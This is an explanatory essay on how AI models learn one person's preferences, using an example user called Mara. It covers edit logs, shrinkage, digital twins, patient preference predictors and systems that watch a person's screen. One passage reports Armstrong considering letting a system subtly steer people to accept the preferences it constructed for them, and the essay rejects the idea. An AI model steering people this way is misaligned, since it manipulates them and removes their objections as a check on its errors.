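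From Mara's edits to the email, DoubleAgents would learn that she shortened the thanks. It should learn nothing from her replacing an acceptance with an offer to talk. Ignoring that change would keep it from inferring that she generally avoids promotions, but would also discard the part of the correction that matters most to her.

It is hard to describe an edit without hinting at a motive. In one sample summary in the instructions, the user removed Tracy and Jack from a plan but kept others, such as Tanya and Adam, "who are both faculty members". A model that read this later could easily infer that the user prefers to invite faculty.

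Ten people tried DoubleAgents on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7, and their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. One participant said it had picked up their style, "so I edited fewer times this time". But by the second day participants also had a day's practice, and no group used a version that didn't learn from edits, so the study can't show how much learning from edits helped.

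### Facts that look like tastes

Suppose the assistant suggests meeting on Monday, and Mara changes it to Tuesday because her manager is away on Monday. A system that treated every correction as a lasting preference might suggest Tuesdays from then on. DoubleAgents avoids this mistake by ignoring content.

The same problem is more serious in medicine, where doctors correct AI drafts of their notes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters from one such drafting product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that was missing from those inputs. The addition may be correct, but training a model to imitate it teaches the model to invent test results.

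Real edits of this kind are private, so the researchers trained models on simulated ones. They had a language model revise AI summaries of hospital stays to match summaries clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made three models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records in eight cases. After the researchers removed the unsupported edits from the training data, the trained model was at least as good as the untrained one in nine of the ten cases.

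Jeong and colleagues had more trouble separating personal preferences from improvements that any clinician would want. Their automatic classifier agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Because they wanted a better model for everyone, they could discard the edits that seemed personal, whereas an assistant for Mara would need to keep them.

### What people leave unchanged

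Suppose the assistant's draft includes "I look forward to leveraging this opportunity". Mara finds the sentence ugly, but it is late, so she leaves it in. If her other edits are small enough to fall within CIPHER's tolerance, CIPHER will store the description of her preferences that it used to write the draft, as if that description suited her.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts can add to doctors' editing, possibly enough to cancel out the time saved. How much people change also depends on how the AI's suggestions are displayed, not only on the quality of the text. In *AnchoredAI* (2025), people revised documents with AI suggestions shown either in a chat window or as comments attached to particular passages. With the comments, they pasted in fewer words and changed less of the document,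 but the quality of the revisions was similar.

People's beliefs about who wrote a draft also affect how much they edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which researchers edited abstracts of scientific papers. When the researchers didn't know who had written an abstract, they edited AI-generated ones less than human ones. When they did know, they edited both by similar amounts, mainly because they edited the human ones less. A system that measured its success by edit distance could therefore appear to improve or get worse because of a label on the draft.

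Drafts can also anchor people, so that what they write stays closer to the draft than it would if they had started without one. If a draft thanks Mara's manager for the generous salary, Mara may write a paragraph about salary and never mention the hours, which matter more to her. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI suggestions shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating and developing the suggested ones.

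Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes an experiment with questions from 100 invented cancer patients. The replies clinicians wrote by hand differed significantly in content from both GPT-4's drafts and the replies clinicians wrote with the help of those drafts. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but a draft can also remind a clinician of something worth including. An assistant could estimate how its drafts affect Mara by occasionally letting her write without one and comparing the results. Otherwise, it may learn from texts that its own drafts have shaped and then produce more drafts like them.

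A draft that the user sends unchanged is the hardest case to interpret. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Three quarters of the doctors said the drafts were safe to use.

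The messages were simulated and the errors were medical, so the figures may not apply to Mara's emails. They do illustrate how much a learner's conclusion depends on what it assumes about how carefully users check drafts. Suppose half of the assistant's drafts suit Mara, and she sends 90% of those unedited. If she also sends 40% of the unsuitable ones unedited, an unedited draft has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%, chance of suiting her. A learner that assumed she sent only 5% of unsuitable drafts unedited would put the chance at 95%.

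Acceptance may also become less informative as an assistant improves. Medical Economics quotes the researchers as suggesting that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts had nothing wrong with them. If Mara came to trust her assistant so much that she sent 70% of unsuitable drafts unedited, the 69% would fall to 56%. The assistant could give less weight to drafts she sends within seconds, since she can hardly have read them, but a long delay wouldn't prove she had.

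## What goes wrong when all the data come from one person?

Mara's corrections are better evidence about Mara than anyone else's, but an assistant that learns only from her has a small and lopsided record. As the record grows, some of the resulting errors shrink, others stay the same, and a few get worse because the assistant gives a longer record more weight.

### Too few observations

Suppose the assistant scores each of Mara's emails for bluntness, on a scale where 0 is the average for all users. Her scores vary widely because she writes differently to her sister than to her manager, so three emails could misrepresent how she usually writes.

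The standard remedy is shrinkage, which means pulling the estimate for one person towards the average of a population when that person's data are few:

estimate = *w* × (her own average) + (1 − *w*) × (population average)

*w* = *nt*/(*nt* + *s*)

Here *n* is the number of her emails, *t* is the variance between people in their usual bluntness, and *s* is the variance in bluntness among one person's emails. If *t* is 1 and *s* is 9, three emails get a weight of 3/12, or 0.25, and 27 emails get 27/36, or 0.75.

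Shrinkage reduces the average error across all users. An estimate based only on a person's own three emails has an expected squared error of *s*/*n*, which is 3. Assuming that everyone is average gives an error of 1, so taking the three emails at face value is less accurate than ignoring them. The shrunk estimate has an error of 0.75.

But the benefit is uneven, because the assistant misreads unusual people most. Suppose Mara's true average is 2, which makes her blunter than all but about one person in 40. On average, the assistant will estimate her at 0.5 after three emails and 1.5 after 27, while it will estimate a typical person correctly both times. With 27 emails, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error from 0.33 to 0.19 for the typical person but raises it from 0.33 to 0.44 for Mara. More emails reduce this problem, and after 171 the assistant gives Mara's own average a weight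 of 0.95.

The choice of population also matters when there are few data. If the assistant compared Mara with her colleagues, and they averaged 1, it would put her at 1.25 after three emails. If they averaged −1, it would put her at −0.25 and wrongly conclude that Mara, one of the bluntest people in the population, was slightly more tactful than most.

### Twenty-seven emails that are worth three

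The formula assumes that each email is a separate piece of evidence. If Mara wrote all 27 in one week, while she was covering for a sick colleague, they share the same workload and probably the same mood. When every pair of observations has a correlation of ρ, *n* of them are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 27 emails are worth 27/8.8, or about three. They deserve a weight of about 0.25, but an assistant that simply counted them would give them 0.75.

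Collecting more emails from the same week would barely help, since even a thousand would give no more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent emails. Emails from other weeks would help much more. If Mara had written the 27 emails over nine unrelated weeks, three in each, they would give as much information as about 17 independent ones. The size of a log is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn from it about a person, especially when software records every key press and a single evening produces thousands of traces.

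### Habits that never vary

Now suppose that Mara is no blunter than average when she is rested, but she writes every email late at night, when tiredness adds two points. Her emails again average 2. The assistant estimates her bluntness at 0.5 after three emails and 1.5 after 27, and its estimate approaches 2 as the log grows. It would make the same estimates if Mara really were blunt, but here they become less accurate with each email.

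Averaging can't remove an error that every email shares, only errors that differ from one email to the next and so tend to cancel out. The assistant can't detect a shared error from her log either, since a blunt person and a tired person could write exactly the same emails. It would need a contrast, such as a few emails she wrote in the morning. Emails from a week's holiday with a different routine could be more informative than another year of emails written late at night.

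The assistant can also get a contrast from other people's data. If many users wrote both early and late, it could estimate how much blunter people become when tired and subtract that amount from Mara's scores. This would help only if she reacts to tiredness roughly as they do.

Whether the two points are an error depends on what the assistant is for. An answer of 2 is right if the assistant only has to predict her next late-night email, but wrong if it is drafting a letter she will have to stand by in the morning.

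### Situations that never came up

A long and varied log can still omit situations that matter. If Mara has never had to choose between a deadline and a friend's wedding, the log contains no direct evidence of which she would put first. Some of her choices also reveal more than others.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) calculates how many decisions an observer must see to learn one person's priorities. Its main example is an emergency room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of *c*, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − *c*. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. An observer who knows those probabilities can therefore learn *c* by finding the probability at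 which the doctor starts to treat.

To estimate *c* to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the observer needs at most

*m* = ln(2/δ)/(*p*ε)

decisions, where *p* measures how densely the cases are packed around the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then *p* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the observer needs about 740. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do much better in general.

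Difficult decisions are informative because people with different priorities make them differently. If every patient either certainly was or certainly wasn't having a heart attack, all sensible doctors would make the same decisions, and we couldn't infer *c* however many decisions we observed. Similarly, suppose Mara decides whether to interrupt her manager's holiday when problems arise. If every problem so far has been either clearly urgent, like a fire, or clearly trivial, like a broken stapler, we can't tell from the log of her decisions how she weighs a needless interruption against a harmful delay.

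The result assumes a great deal about how the doctor decides, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. Laidlaw and Russell relax these assumptions a little. If the doctor ignores some of the evidence, such as a heart tracing, and the observer knows which evidence the doctor ignores, the observer needs about as many decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know, halving the permitted error can require four times as many decisions instead of twice as many, and the method works only under an extra technical condition. The observer must also know how likely each patient was to be having a heart attack, which is hard in medicine, and the equivalent is harder for Mara's workplace problems. People are probably most erratic when a decision is close, and this method gets its information from close decisions.

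An observer could create informative situations instead of waiting for them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider a learner that can watch the same agent in several environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value square *y*, but less. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least 11, it must value *y*.

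Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. Some reward functions differ only in scale, and no experiment can tell them apart, but the difference rarely matters. Others lead to the same behaviour only in the environments the learner has seen, so observing behaviour in new environments can tell them apart.

A learner that could design any environment it liked would need only about 20 of them to work out how much an agent values each of 100 situations. The learner first pairs up the situations and lets the agent choose within each pair, which eliminates half of the candidates for the best one. About seven such rounds identify the best situation, and another seven identify the worst. The learner then offers the agent a choice between staying in each remaining situation and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. By adjusting the odds over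 about seven more rounds, it can place every situation on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.01.

This procedure requires an agent that always chooses perfectly and a learner that sees what the agent would do everywhere. Amin and Singh also tested a more limited learner that could only build walls in a simulated maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many ways of inferring these values from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses several tasks, with the aim of learning rewards that carry over to new tasks.

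An assistant can't redesign Mara's job to see how she responds, and she would have good reason to object if it tried. But it can use changes that happen anyway, such as a new manager or a month without travel. It may learn more about her intentions from her behaviour just before and after such a change than from years of routine.

### Records of a former self

Old traces may describe someone who has since changed. Suppose Mara was blunt for years and became much more tactful after a training course, and 24 of her 27 emails date from before the course. Averaging all 27 gives a steadier estimate than averaging the last three, but it mostly describes how she used to write. If the assistant discards the older emails, only three remain, and the weight on her own data falls back to 0.25. The assistant can compromise by giving older emails less weight, but how quickly the weight should fall with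 age depends on how quickly she changes, which it also has to estimate from her data.

Opinions can shift within days. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that trust in AI advice fell after an average of about 44 hours, with 32 of 40 changed ratings going down. Ratings of relevance changed even more often, in 54 of 71 cases, but in both directions. The 71 cases came from so few people that they provide less evidence than 71 independent cases would, and the statistical evidence for the fall in trust was borderline (*p* = 0.045).

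People can change their answers without changing their preferences. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that an AI model had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. That person had gained information but may have wanted the same thing throughout. People also answer inconsistently for no clear reason. To distinguish a lasting change in preference from new information or inconsistency, a learner needs repeated observations over a long period. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) builds models of individuals from long-running surveys, partly because these surveys follow the same people over many years and record events in their lives.

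### Building one person's preferences from fragments

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the impossibility theorem, has proposed a way to construct a single person's utility function that relies less on what they happen to have done. It starts from "partial preferences", which are mental comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect. Mara might think that turning down the post would be worse if her colleagues heard about it, without having a view on anything else. The proposal avoids the theorem by treating these thoughts as her preferences, which is an assumption that goes beyond behaviour.

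The construction works roughly like this:

1. The system collects partial preferences, along with how strongly the person holds each one. Short hypothetical questions fill in those that the person hasn't had occasion to form.
2. It groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover new situations.
3. It puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, so that conflicting preferences produce a compromise.
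4. It adjusts the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be less timid.

This addresses several weaknesses of a one-person log. Hypothetical questions can cover situations Mara has never faced. If she said she wished she were less curt when tired, that would flag a habit her emails can't expose. The proposal also describes her preferences only at a particular time. Armstrong notes that a very short period would give too much weight to momentary urges, while a longer one would leave more room for drift or manipulation.

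However, nobody can read partial preferences directly from a brain, so the system would have to infer them from what people say and do, which is difficult. Asking about a preference can also create one, so Armstrong wants the questions to be brief and close to ordinary life. The second step may be the hardest. Someone can value conscious happiness without knowing how to tell which unfamiliar beings are conscious, and grouping that preference with similar ones wouldn't help them decide.

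Armstrong accepts that the system would be constructing the result, and that other reasonable choices would produce a different one. The hope is that all of these possible results would avoid disasters. People might still reject the result simply because a machine had told them what they want. Armstrong suggests involving them in the construction, but also considers letting the system subtly steer them towards accepting the result. Steering them would be a bad idea, because their objections are one of the few ways to discover that the construction went wrong.

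### Testing models of individuals

Researchers have recently tested how well a language model can represent one person when given a lot of information about them. Such a model, often called a digital twin, is usually given interviews and survey answers instead of behavioural traces, but the tests show whether more data about a person improve predictions about them.

The most encouraging results come from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which they have since revised using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on society. Participants also completed surveys and played games for money, and repeated both two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General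 Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
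| The same, with a model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting someone's answers from their age, race, politics and so on was barely better than assuming they would give the most common answer. The interview helped a great deal, and most of its benefit remained with a random 80% of the transcript removed. The model still matched 67.1% of answers after that cut.

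But the interview and survey answers didn't help at all in predicting people's choices in the games, which included dividing money with a stranger and deciding whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on those answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so there was room for better predictions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. An assistant would probably have the same difficulty predicting what Mara will do, as opposed to what she will say.

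In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the twins and 1,784 of the people. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the response scale. The correlation between the twins' and people's answers to the same question measures how well the twins distinguished people from one another.

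| Information the model had | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Answering at random gave an accuracy of 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers therefore made them somewhat better at telling people apart, but hardly any more accurate about what each person said. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result from another analysis of twins built from the same survey. Their accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

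Peng and colleagues describe the twins as "shrunk" towards the underlying model. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own. This resembles statistical shrinkage but lacks its justification, because statistical shrinkage pulls an estimate towards the real population average, and does so less as data accumulate. The twins stayed close to the model's version of a typical person even when given 500 of a real person's answers.

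The newer simulations in Park and colleagues' study did better in this respect. Those based on interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain part of the difference. General Social Survey questions are close to what people discuss in an interview about their lives, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately used varied and new studies.

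### Why a general portrait isn't enough

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain much of this pattern. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate business travel at 50 out of 100 on average and Mara rates it at 20, her deviation is −30. A model that predicts the average well can look accurate even if it cannot predict Mara's deviation at all.

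Many models do little more than that. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins built from the 500-question survey were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the language model in all four datasets they examined, including that one.

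The models missed stable differences between people, not just noise. In the 500-question survey, 2,058 people answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. About a tenth of this stable part reflected a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The rest was specific to the question, as when someone hates travel but doesn't mind long hours. The language model recovered about 10% of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

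So a thousand general facts about Mara may be less useful to an assistant than one earlier decision she made about travel. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), a study of 301 young adult smokers, supports this. Digital twins that had a person's past ratings of anti-smoking messages predicted that person's ratings of other messages better than standard models did. The past ratings were the same kind of judgement as the ones being predicted.

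Other people's data can also make one person's data more useful. Ahn and colleagues used a simple statistical method to learn, from other participants, how earlier survey answers relate to each new question. In the 500-question survey, this method explained about 15% of the variation in people's deviations, compared with 5% for the language model. The language model was at a disadvantage because it had no answers to the new questions, but the result still shows that the records contained information about individuals that the model didn't extract.

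Giving a language model extra training on human answers (fine-tuning) doesn't reliably solve the problem. The two fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the question-specific part than the originals did. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better, perhaps because they trained it on other people's answers to the same questions it was then tested on.

Average scores can also hide poor results for unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) checks personality predictions separately for people with low and high scores, and finds that models often predict scores close to the typical ones, even when their average error is small. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people who were better educated, had higher incomes or held moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, richer information reduced the accuracy gaps between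 education and income groups until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. If Mara is unusual, she should care more about how an assistant performs for people like her than about its average score.

### People who can no longer be asked

Doctors sometimes have to choose a treatment for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia and left no instructions. Relatives then try to decide as the patient would have, but they often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful. To help, researchers have proposed predicting what the patient would have chosen.

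*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to find how answers vary with characteristics such as age and religion, then predict what a patient would want from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing. The proposal was theoretical, and its authors had not built one.

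Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the system faces a dilemma. If the patient's emails and posts contain evidence of what they would want, relatives and doctors would do better to read it themselves. Fine-tuning removes the date, the recipient and any sign that a remark was a joke, so the model could give a bitter comment from 15 years ago the same weight as a careful letter from last month. If the writing contains no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, as the earlier predictor did, but sounds like the patient.

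The last danger is realistic. *Who are you?* (2026) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on someone's messages captured their everyday chat style better, while looking up relevant messages captured their opinions and preferences better. Marchegiani proposes a lookup system that would search the patient's records and show relatives the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment.

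The dilemma is less clear-cut than it seems, because a record can contain evidence of a preference that the person never stated. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and provided some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Relatives could draw such inferences from retrieved passages, but only if the search found the right ones, and a search about ventilators may miss a remark about a grandfather's last years. For the remaining half of the questions, a model has little evidence except what people in general would say, as Marchegiani fears.

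In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who support the P4, reply to their critics. They cite another team's early prototype, which used somewhat different methods and predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. Its developers say this is at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. As with digital twins, such a figure means little without the accuracy of always predicting the most common choice. Earp and colleagues also cite a figure of about 85% from the original version of Park and colleagues' study. That figure measured accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the percentage of answers predicted correctly, and the survey questions weren't about medical treatment.

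Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check these predictions properly. The patient can't confirm them at the time and may die without regaining the ability. Even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness, so their later opinion may not match what they would have said before. The same problem affects relatives' guesses, so Earp and colleagues recommend comparing the methods on healthy people who answer questions about hypothetical illnesses. This is a sensible test, but most healthy people have never faced such a choice, and their answers may be a poor guide to what they would want if they faced one.

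Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would avoid part of the problem. A P4 could draft written instructions for a person's future care while that person is still well and can correct its mistakes. However, people might approve a plausible draft without thinking hard about it, as doctors sometimes do with AI-drafted replies to their patients.

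## How well do systems that watch a person's computer use infer their goals?

An assistant that reads only Mara's emails misses the teacher-training courses she looks up, her messages to her sister, and the half hour she spends comparing salaries. Several research groups have built systems that watch the whole screen and describe in ordinary sentences what the person is doing and why.

### From screenshots to statements

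Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a design that later systems build on:

1. When the person types or clicks, a program takes a screenshot. An AI model that can read images transcribes it and describes what the person did.
2. A privacy filter drops material that the person probably wouldn't want recorded.
3. A language model turns the rest into statements about the person. It gives each statement a confidence from 1 to 10 and estimates how quickly it will go out of date.
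4. The system looks up earlier statements on the same subject.
5. The language model revises the old and new statements together and sets a new confidence.

In one example, the system records with confidence 6 that a user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, and later, also with confidence 6, that the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It merges these into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10. The second observation is good evidence that the user likes recipes, but "distracted" implies that the user would rather be working, which neither observation shows.

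Eighteen people each supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. They marked 76% as accurate, including every one with a confidence of 10. Two simplified versions of the system, one of which couldn't look up or revise earlier statements, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. Shaikh and colleagues argue that the full system's main advantage is more trustworthy confidence scores. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence (rescaled from 0 to 1) and the truth (1 for an accurate statement, 0 for an inaccurate one). The full system scored 0.17, where lower is better.

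That is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18. When five people let the system watch their screens for five days, they judged 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues explain that the errors came mostly from too little confidence, which they consider safer than too much. Still, the confidence values would have been little help to an assistant deciding which statements about Mara to act on.

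The statements ranged from plain facts, such as where someone worked, to "P4 is unhappy with their job", which P4 marked as correct. Some mistakes came from treating whatever appeared in the record as a sign of the person's interests. One model drew its conclusions from a phishing email. Mara's screen would similarly show many things that other people wanted her to see.

### Behaviour latticing

Statements like these mostly describe what people do. *Behavior Latticing*, published in April 2026, tries to infer their motives by building a lattice with three layers:

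- The bottom layer contains observations, such as Mara opening the description of the new post four times.
- The middle layer contains insights about a single day. A language model searches the day's observations for patterns and conflicts, and proposes a motive that would explain each one.
- The top layer contains insights that span several days. The model produces them by searching the middle layer in the same way.

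An observation can support several insights or none. Someone who spends the day on small administrative tasks may be taking on too much if they have also volunteered for extra duties, or procrastinating if they have important work unfinished. Because the model sees the whole day at once, it can connect seemingly unrelated events. It might link Mara's deleted refusal to two invitations she accepted and later cancelled, and conclude that she finds it hard to say no. But each layer draws only on the one below, so the top layer can repeat a mistake from the middle layer without checking the observations.

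Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated insights from the lattice and statements from Shaikh and colleagues' system, giving 174 ratings in all. For depth, they said how far they agreed that a statement "reveals something important about who I am, not just what I do". The scale ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree):

| Average rating | Lattice insights | General User Model statements |
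|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The lattice clearly produced deeper statements, but the paper's claim that it did so without sacrificing accuracy is too strong. The paper bases this claim on a difference in accuracy that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). That result is consistent with anything from a very slight gain in accuracy to a loss of about 0.9 points, and nine people are too few to narrow the range.

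Even a small loss of accuracy could be harmful, because a mistake about a motive does more damage than a mistake about a fact. If the assistant wrongly records that Mara uses a certain calendar, she will probably notice the first time it matters. If it wrongly concludes that her friends distract her from her career, it may keep suggesting quieter evenings without her ever learning why. The system made this kind of mistake with one participant when it treated the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad, and the insight made him wonder, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" Another participant found that several insights described her only as she was during spring break, when the system had watched her.

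The researchers also tested whether the insights made an assistant more useful. Twelve other people recorded their screens. The system inferred insights from the first three days and used the last day to find tasks it could help with. It then proposed actions for 35 tasks, with half the actions based on the insights and half on ordinary facts about the task. For a student writing a project report, the ordinary assistant offered an outline. The assistant with insights had inferred that she switched between websites when work felt uncertain, so it offered to divide the report into small steps with planned breaks.

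On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the insight-based actions 4.60 for addressing their underlying needs and the others 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The ratings are encouraging, but most were for proposals rather than completed work. When the assistant carried out a sample of the actions, it completed 72% of them, and people rated the quality slightly below neutral. The choice of tasks probably also favoured the insight-based actions, because a language model with access to the insights kept only the tasks it rated as likely to benefit from personal knowledge.

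### Letting the person edit the result

Tempo, the system that *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* describes, goes a step further up, to what the psychologist Robert Emmons called strivings. These are pursuits that someone returns to across different parts of life. Tempo sorts behaviour into four levels, which one of its developers illustrates from their own computer:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
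|---|---|---|
| Operation | An event on the screen | Browsing YouTube results for classical music |
| Action | Operations with one immediate purpose | Reading about a footballer after chatting with a friend about a match |
| Activity | Recurring actions with a shared motive | Managing homesickness through music, food, news and family messages |
| Striving | A lasting pursuit behind several activities | Preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad |

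The person can reword a striving, move an activity to another striving, merge two strivings, or remove one. Tempo must respect these changes in its later conclusions. In one case, it had interpreted messages about paperwork as an attempt to gain professional visibility. The developer removed that activity, and Tempo reassigned the messages to research and combined two strivings into one.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the accuracy of the strivings it inferred on a scale from −3 to 3. The ratings averaged 1.25, and 80% were 1 or higher. For each of two reduced versions, 79% were 1 or higher. One version lacked participants' answers to twelve questions about their lives, which they had given before the week began. The other lacked both those answers and the hierarchy, and inferred strivings directly from the screen. The answers and the hierarchy therefore made almost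 no difference to whether people thought a striving was accurate.

Adding participants' own answers raised the share of strivings that they said reflected their priorities from 73% to 87%. The hierarchy made the strivings more representative as a set. When participants rated whether a set reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, the average was 0.07 without the hierarchy and 0.79 with it. Adding their answers to the hierarchy didn't improve that rating, which was 0.57 with both.

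The benefit of the twelve questions is hard to interpret because some were about priorities in work, relationships, health and other areas. Some participants may have recognised themselves in a striving because they had supplied much of it in their answers. One participant complained that Tempo had read too much into "some mundane actions" because of their earlier answers.

The researchers argue that "more data or better models cannot always resolve this ambiguity" about which goal an action serves. Someone who compares rents and schools in another city may want a stable home for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer belong. Another month of their spreadsheets would fit either explanation. This is a milder form of the problem described by the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from their errors. Here, both explanations are sensible, and only the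 person can say which is right.

Sometimes people don't know their own goals either. One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted Tempo to offer several alternatives. When people this unsure edit a striving, they may be deciding what to pursue as much as correcting Tempo's record of their goals.

### Shoppers and searchers

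Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, checked inferences about 46 Amazon shoppers against surveys of their personalities and attitudes to shopping, rather than against the shoppers' reactions to the inferences. The shoppers' browsing records included the pages themselves, so a language model could list what else a shopper might have chosen and suggest beliefs that would explain the choice. The system then wrote seven different portraits of the shopper, each consistent with those beliefs, and averaged the predictions based on them. Where the evidence was weak, it pulled the averages towards those of the general population (shrinkage).

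Chen and colleagues' method predicted twelve of the shoppers' attitudes, such as whether they do a lot of research before buying, with 76.6% accuracy. An exact prediction scores 100%, and each point of error on the five-point scale takes off 25 percentage points. Answering "3" every time would have scored 70% if the shoppers' answers had been spread evenly over the scale. Chen and colleagues compared their method only with two other ways of questioning the language model, which scored about 72%, so it is unclear how much the browsing data contributed.

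For personality, they reported a more demanding comparison. The system's predictions were off by 0.76 points on average, also on a five-point scale. Predicting the published population averages for everyone gave a larger error, 0.84, but predicting the average of these 46 people for everyone gave a smaller one, 0.66. The system couldn't have known that average in advance, but the comparison suggests that it learned little about how the shoppers' personalities differed. Using seven portraits instead of one did help, reducing the error from 0.95 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues think the language model relied on stereotypes, for example by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

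The study also had interviews with the shoppers, but did not use them to check the inferred attitudes. Instead, the researchers compared how well the inferred portraits and profiles based on interviews, surveys and demographics helped a language model predict a shopper's next action. The model predicted the exact action 26% of the time with the inferred portrait, 17% with the interview-based profile, and 19% with neither. Chen and colleagues caution that the inferred portraits suit this task because they describe specific episodes. The paper describes setting sessions aside only for a different test, so the portraits may also have drawn on the same shopping sessions that the model was predicting.

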